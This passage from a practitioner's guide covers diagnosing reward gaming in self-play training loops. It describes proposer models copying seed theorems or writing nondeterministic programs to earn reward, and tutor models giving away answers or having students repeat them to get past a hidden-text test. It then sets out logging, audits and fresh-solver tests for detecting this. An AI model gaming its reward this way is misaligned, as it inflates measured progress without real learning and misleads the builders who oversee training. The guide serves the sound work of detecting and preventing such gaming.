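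The combined reward also reached the difficulty reward's final total in 93 iterations instead of 150, using 40 per cent fewer GPU-hours. Both runs were progressing slowly by then, so a small lead in the total made a large difference in iterations. After 150 iterations, the total was 2,031 with the combined reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward.

The novelty factor compares wording, so a proposer could in principle get round it by rewriting the seed in different notation. In an audit at iteration 40, standardising names raised the share of theorems counted as near-copies from 1.5 to 4.5 per cent. The share rose similarly, from 0.5 to 2.5 per cent, under the difficulty reward, which gave no incentive to copy. The proposer was therefore probably not evading the novelty measure at that point, but a longer run would need later audits.

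### A tutor that gives away the answer

The same problem arises in training tutoring models, where a tutor's reward depends on how much a simulated student improves. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) point out in *The Assistance Dilemma* that an earlier method tested the student on the problem it had just discussed, with the conversation still in view. The tutor could therefore get the highest reward by stating the answer.

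They changed the test in two ways. The student now attempts a new problem that needs the same method but has different numbers, and the loop replaces everything the tutor wrote with the word "(hidden)". Only the student's own notes remain. If its solve rate rises from p before the lesson to q afterwards, the tutor's gain is

(q − p) ÷ (1 − p),

so an improvement from 0.25 to 0.40 counts as 0.20.

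Giving away the answer no longer helped, but the tutor kept doing it. A 4-billion-parameter tutor trained with this test alone gave away the solution in 61 per cent of conversations, and its students' average gain was 0.23. When a separate judge also penalised false statements and giveaways, the giveaway rate fell to 31 per cent. The average gain was 0.25, which is not meaningfully different. Macina and colleagues conclude that training doesn't remove a habit that carries no penalty. Each result comes from one training run, but the difference in giveaway rates is far too large to come from the choice of test conversations.

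During development, some tutors also got around the hidden text by telling the student the answer and asking the student to repeat it, which put the answer into the student's own notes. Other tutors contributed nothing and received the reward for progress the student made by itself.

A proposer that copies reference problems raises the measure of learning without teaching the solver anything new, like a tutor who gives away answers. Hiding the test removes the reward for copying, but a builder who wants to eliminate it also needs to penalise it, as the novelty factor does.

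### What to hide from the proposer, and what it costs

The proposer's prompt should not include the problems that determine the reward or their solutions. In early trials of SOAR, Sundaram and colleagues found that a proposer given seed questions often ended up copying them, so they removed the questions. But Bailey and colleagues found that their proposer was useless unless it was given the target theorems.

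A builder can reconcile the two by dividing the real problems into three groups: one to show the proposer, one to compute its reward and one for the final test. In the Lean experiments, this would mean showing the proposer one theorem and comparing its output with the proof of a different theorem on a similar subject.

The third group is necessary because the rewards gradually leak information about the second. SOAR gives its proposer at most four different numbers a round, so little can leak, whereas Chen, Lu and colleagues score up to 1,024 questions in each of 100 rounds. They report little leakage, but they took their 800 reference questions from a collection they also use as a benchmark, and separate collections would be safer. The reference problems also have to resemble the intended use. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an unrepresentative set could steer the proposer towards the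 wrong skills.

Costs differ far more than the gains do.

| Reward | Real problems needed | Extra work | GPU-hours for 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | None | None beyond estimating the solve rate | 71 |
| Gradient cosine | 32 with full solutions | Computing a gradient for each eligible task | 95 |
| SOAR, reimplemented | About 370 with final answers | 16 short training runs per round | About 1,090, scaled up from 20 rounds |
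| SOAR, original | 359 or 714 with final answers | Four short training runs per set | 1,536 to 1,920 |

The first three rows use the same 7-billion-parameter model and hardware. The original SOAR used a smaller model on different processors, so its figure is only roughly comparable. For most builders, only the gradient reward takes little enough compute to be practical. They could check whether the tasks with the highest cosines still improve the solver by occasionally training a few copies of it on those tasks.

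## Watching a run and telling gaming from other failures

To tell gaming from other failures, the builder needs measurements that don't depend on the proposer's reward. It is best to collect them from the first step, because most of the tests compare recent tasks with early ones.

### What to log

Every ten steps or so, the log should record:

- the proposer's average reward, next to the solver's accuracy on target problems kept out of training;
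- the solver's agreement with itself, next to its true accuracy on problems with known answers, if a vote supplies any of the labels;
- the average length of the tasks, and the share that have a recurring form, such as a conclusion made of "or" clauses;
- the share of tasks that nearly copy an example in the prompt or an earlier task;
- the share of admitted programs whose output changes when they run again in a new process;
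- the number of tasks that remain after each stage of the loop, with a reason for every rejection;
- the entropy of both roles, which measures how varied their outputs are.

The builder should also save the tasks themselves, along with their prompts and the solver's answers, and several hundred tasks from the untrained proposer.

The usual sign of gaming is a growing gap between reward and accuracy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately induced reward hacking by training models on biased rewards. After a certain step, the biased reward kept rising while an unbiased one levelled off or fell. That step varied a lot between runs, so a single check at a fixed point could miss the divergence. The gap between agreement and true accuracy can open earlier, as it did when Pu and colleagues let a few invalid tasks through their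 gate.

Small test sets make these comparisons unreliable. When accuracy is near one half, the standard error is 7 percentage points with 50 problems and about 2 with 500. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, mentions a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew to 500 samples. Copy rates also depend on the threshold used. *CompassPlay* counts a theorem as a copy when its token overlap with the original is above 0.8, which can miss copies with renamed variables. For tasks written from documents, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, suggests also checking whether the proposer keeps returning to the same few sources.

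Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, log many of these measurements. Their loop adapts an 8-billion-parameter model to one programming problem at a time, using practice problems that a proposer writes for it. They never use the measurements as rewards or filters, or to choose a checkpoint. This is sensible because a proposer trained against a measurement could learn to satisfy it, and the builder would lose an independent check.

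Two measurements that Yoshiyama and colleagues used are easy to add to other loops. One is the average reward of the four best proposals in each step, alongside the average for all proposals. In their runs, the overall average stayed low but the top four did much better, so the proposer still had something to learn from. The other is the solve rate of the frozen starting model on each step's new tasks. If the current solver does better than the frozen one on the same tasks, it has learned something, even if its solve rate is flat because the tasks are getting harder. But it may have learned only a trick that works on generated tasks, so accuracy on the target problems still has to be measured separately. These diagnostics looked good on average over 28 target problems, although the method brought almost no improvement on the nine hardest.

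### What changes in an ordinary run

Some of these measurements change even in runs that are going well. Chae and colleagues' re-run of *Absolute Zero* gives a useful baseline: the later questions were harder and drew longer responses, especially from the trained model.

Entropy fell during training in both the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models. It fell less when the proposer was frozen, probably because the shared network then received updates for only one role. The proposer's outputs were more varied than the solver's throughout.

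The trained models did better than the originals on coding and mathematics benchmarks when given only a few attempts at each problem. With many attempts, the originals did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Self-play seems to have made the solver more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. A builder who allows many attempts per problem when testing may see no improvement even in a sound run.

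Lowering the target difficulty to a solve rate of one half had little effect on entropy and slightly reduced accuracy. A builder worried about falling entropy should probably try something else first, such as a direct reward for variety.

On their own, harder tasks, longer responses and lower entropy are therefore weak evidence of gaming. But Chae and colleagues don't report checking the questions for faults, so their runs may have included some gaming.

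### Symptoms and their other causes

| Symptom | If the proposer is gaming | Innocent explanation | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rises but target accuracy doesn't | Its tasks score well and teach little | The solver is near its limit, or the test set is too small | Train fresh solvers on early and late tasks |
| Reward jumps within a few steps | It has found a loophole | It has learned the output format | Plot the reward for valid tasks only |
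| Solve rate falls | Its tasks are ambiguous or random | The tasks are honestly harder | Resample, then try a stronger solver |
| Agreement rises above true accuracy | Its questions attract a popular wrong answer | The questions are sound but too hard for a vote | Check the labels and the wording by hand |
| Tasks become longer or more alike | It is padding them to cause failures | They need more steps of real reasoning | Remove the extra parts and solve them again |
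| Copy rate rises | The reward favours resemblance | The examples in the prompt encourage copying | Give a frozen proposer the same prompts |
| More programs fail a repeat execution | Unstable outputs earn more | An overloaded machine is causing timeouts | Re-execute on an idle machine in fresh processes |
| Reward falls to zero | Unlikely, since gaming should raise the reward | A starved proposer, solver entropy collapse or a software bug | Count the tasks at each stage and plot the solve rates |

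The jump in the second row has happened in practice. The LessWrong post *reproducing absolute zero* describes a spike in the proposer's reward from negative to positive when the model learned to format its responses correctly.

For the last row, the quickest check is the distribution of solve rates. If nearly all tasks have a rate of exactly 0 or 1, the builder should check whether the solver's entropy has collapsed, as it did in Bailey and colleagues' run with CISPO. If tasks disappear before the solver attempts them, the more likely cause is the gate or a bug.

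Early plateaus are common too. *Tool-R0* found that self-play with weaker models often stopped improving after a few iterations. In Pu and colleagues' strictly gated run, learning was fast for 160 steps, slower until about step 440, and then stopped. In their experiments with a leaky gate, the share of tasks entering the pool rose only in the runs where the solver had collapsed, so a rise in that share is not necessarily a sign of recovery.

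### Testing the suspects

The easiest test is to run each suspect program again, which the builder should do in several new processes with different hash seeds. If all six orders are equally likely, the program that joins three words from a set would give the same order in five processes only about once in 1,300 trials. The builder should count timeouts separately, because a busy machine can make a sound program time out.

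The next step is to make perhaps 64 new attempts at each task that looks suspicious after eight, because many of these tasks were just unlucky. At a true solve rate of 0.25, this reduces the standard error from 0.15 to 0.05. The wrong answers are often more informative than the solve rate. If nearly all of them match, the reference answer may be wrong or the question may have two readings, although a common mistake produces the same pattern. Raising the limit on answer length can also help distinguish a hard problem from a test that passes at random, because extra working should improve results only on the hard problem.

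Testing a different solver can then show whether the difficulty depends on the model. *RSIMed* (2026) did this for medical questions, comparing tasks a model had written for itself with tasks written by GPT-5.5. All four solvers more often gave a mix of right and wrong answers on the self-generated tasks. That rules out a weakness specific to one solver, but ambiguous questions would give the same result.

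A second comparison in *RSIMed* avoids most of that problem by keeping only the multiple-choice tasks that GPT-5.5 answered correctly eight times out of eight. A task that GPT-5.5 gets right half the time by luck would pass this filter once in 256 trials. Among the remaining tasks, the self-generated ones were still slightly harder. Gemma, another model, scored 1.5 points lower on them, and the student scored 1.8 points lower. The filter can't remove a question whose reference answer is based on a misreading that GPT-5.5 makes every time.

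Training fresh solvers takes more compute than any other test, but it is the only one that directly measures how much solvers learn from the tasks. The builder takes equal numbers of early and late tasks, trains several copies of one checkpoint on each set, and tests the copies on the target problems. Sundaram and colleagues compared their proposers this way, training two or three new solvers for each. A checkpoint from the middle of the run is usually the fairest starting point, because late tasks may be too hard for the untrained model. Adding a third set, written by a frozen proposer, shows whether training the proposer has done harm.

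### How many tasks to read

Someone also has to read the tasks. If a fraction r of the pool is bad, the chance of finding no bad task in n random ones is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n.

With 100 tasks and no bad ones, the bound is about 3 per cent.

| Tasks read | Bad tasks found | Upper bound on the bad share |
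|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 10.2% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

If an audit of 100 tasks finds no faults, a pool of 10,000 could still contain up to 300 bad ones. This limit assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor misses half of them, the limit rises to about 6 per cent of the pool, or 600 tasks.

The sample of tasks has to be random. Reading the strangest tasks is a good way to find new faults, but it doesn't show how common they are. A separate random sample from the tenth of tasks with the highest rewards is also worth reading, because gaming should be concentrated there. Whoever reads the tasks should see early and late ones mixed together, without step numbers, so they don't judge the late ones more harshly.

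### A bug that looked like a weak proposer

*When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, a student report by Allen and Stäblein for a 2026 Stanford course, documents two failures in which the proposer was not gaming its reward. They used a 0.5-billion-parameter model, 50 test problems and one run per configuration, but they logged the loop at every step and traced one failure to a specific line of reasoning in the code.

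The tasks are Countdown puzzles, in which the solver must reach a target using arithmetic on a few given numbers. For example, 26, 4 and 2 make 44 as (26 − 4) × 2. A program tries every combination to check that each proposed puzzle has a solution.

In one run, the proposer had a high learning rate and only a weak penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. Its puzzles became easier until the solver got almost all of them right. The proposer was rewarded only for solve rates from 0.05 to 0.75, so its reward fell to zero. The solver also became erratic on the 50 test problems. In sixteen attempts at each, it never solved 19 of them and solved another 19 at least twelve times. Some of those failures came from the test itself, because a limit on answer length cut off 269 of 271 failed attempts before they reached an answer.

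A more cautious run failed in the opposite direction. It used a lower learning rate, a stronger penalty and a reward that peaked at a solve rate of 0.4:

reward = max(0, 1 − 2.5 × |solve rate − 0.4|).

The average solve rate in the log was only 0.05, partly because the puzzles were too hard but mostly because of a bug. The training code required the number of puzzles to be a multiple of eight and rounded it down, so when the proposer wrote seven solvable puzzles out of sixteen, the code discarded all seven. As a result, the proposer received a reward on only about 29 per cent of steps.

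The log recorded a solve rate of zero for each step without puzzles, which made the puzzles look harder than they were. On the steps with puzzles, the average solve rate was 0.17. The log also showed 14.5 per cent of proposals as valid, although after the repair the proposer supplied about five to eight valid puzzles out of sixteen. The logged share was always exactly 0 or 50 per cent, a clue that a plot of the average alone would have hidden.

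Allen and Stäblein fixed the bug by filling incomplete batches with puzzles from a fixed collection. The solve rate then rose to around its target, but the solver did no better. With one attempt per problem, the best surviving checkpoint from the corrected run solved 45.5 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent for the run with the bug and 54.7 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning on fixed puzzles. There were too few problems to be sure of the order of these three, but the results show no sign that the generated puzzles helped.

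The repaired run also collapsed at about step 56. Its training rewards had recovered by step 85, but a checkpoint from near the end solved only 36.2 per cent of the test problems. A builder who watched only the training rewards would have thought the run had recovered.

### From symptoms to a decision

The procedure might work as follows on a loop that trains a solver to predict the output of Python programs. The numbers are invented. The gate runs each program twice in one process, and the proposer's reward is 1 minus the solve rate when the solver sometimes succeeds.

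| Measurement (invented) | Step 100 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's average reward | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on 1,000 target problems | 52% | 51% |
| Average program length | 14 lines | 15 lines |
| Near-copies | 2% | 3% |
| Admitted programs that change output in a new process | 3% | 19% |
| Tasks written, admitted and sometimes solved per step | 64, 48, 30 | 64, 47, 33 |
| Solver entropy | 0.50 | 0.47 |

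The reward has risen without a gain in accuracy, and more programs fail a repeat execution, which matches two rows of the symptom table. The proposer isn't starved, since many tasks still earn a reward, and the solver's entropy has hardly changed. The builder reruns 200 recent programs on an idle machine, using five new processes for each. The outputs of 38 programs differ between processes and none times out, so machine load is not the cause.

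The prompts now include some unstable programs as examples, and the proposer may be imitating them. To check, the builder gives the same prompts to a frozen copy of the starting model. Of the copy's first 200 admitted programs, 12 (6 per cent) are unstable. Imitation can explain part of the rise from 3 to 19 per cent, but most of it appears only in the trained proposer. Unstable programs also receive higher rewards, averaging 0.74 compared with 0.59 for stable ones. This is good evidence of gaming, though a second run with a different reward would give stronger evidence.

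The stable programs may still be useful. A stronger solver gets 80 per cent of the hard ones right, and two of 100 randomly audited tasks are bad. The builder then trains three fresh solvers, all starting from the step-200 checkpoint, on each of three sets of 500 tasks.

| Training tasks (invented) | Average gain on the target problems |
|---|---|
| Late tasks, including unstable ones | 0.5 points |
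| Late tasks, stable ones only | 3.0 points |
| Stable tasks from the frozen proposer | 1.5 points |

Results within each set differ by about half a point. The trained proposer's stable tasks are still more useful than the frozen one's, so the builder tightens the gate. Each program must now produce the same output in five processes with different seeds. The builder also gives rejected programs a lower reward than any valid one, removes the unstable programs from the pool, and returns both models to their step-100 checkpoints, because the later ones have already learned from the bad tasks.

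Other results would have called for a different decision:

- If the late stable tasks had taught less than early ones, the fault would lie in what the reward favours, and the builder should change the reward.
- If the frozen proposer's tasks had taught just as much, freezing the proposer would be simpler and would stop the drift.
- If no set had produced a gain, the builder should stop the run and keep the checkpoint with the best target accuracy.

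Freezing the proposer needs this kind of test first because it can lower accuracy. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, removing the proposer's training lowered average accuracy across the benchmarks from 81.6 to 75.1 per cent.

After the restart, the builder should repeat the random audit every 50 steps or so. The new gate removes the reward for unstable outputs, but the proposer still earns more whenever the solver fails, and re-execution may not detect the next fault.
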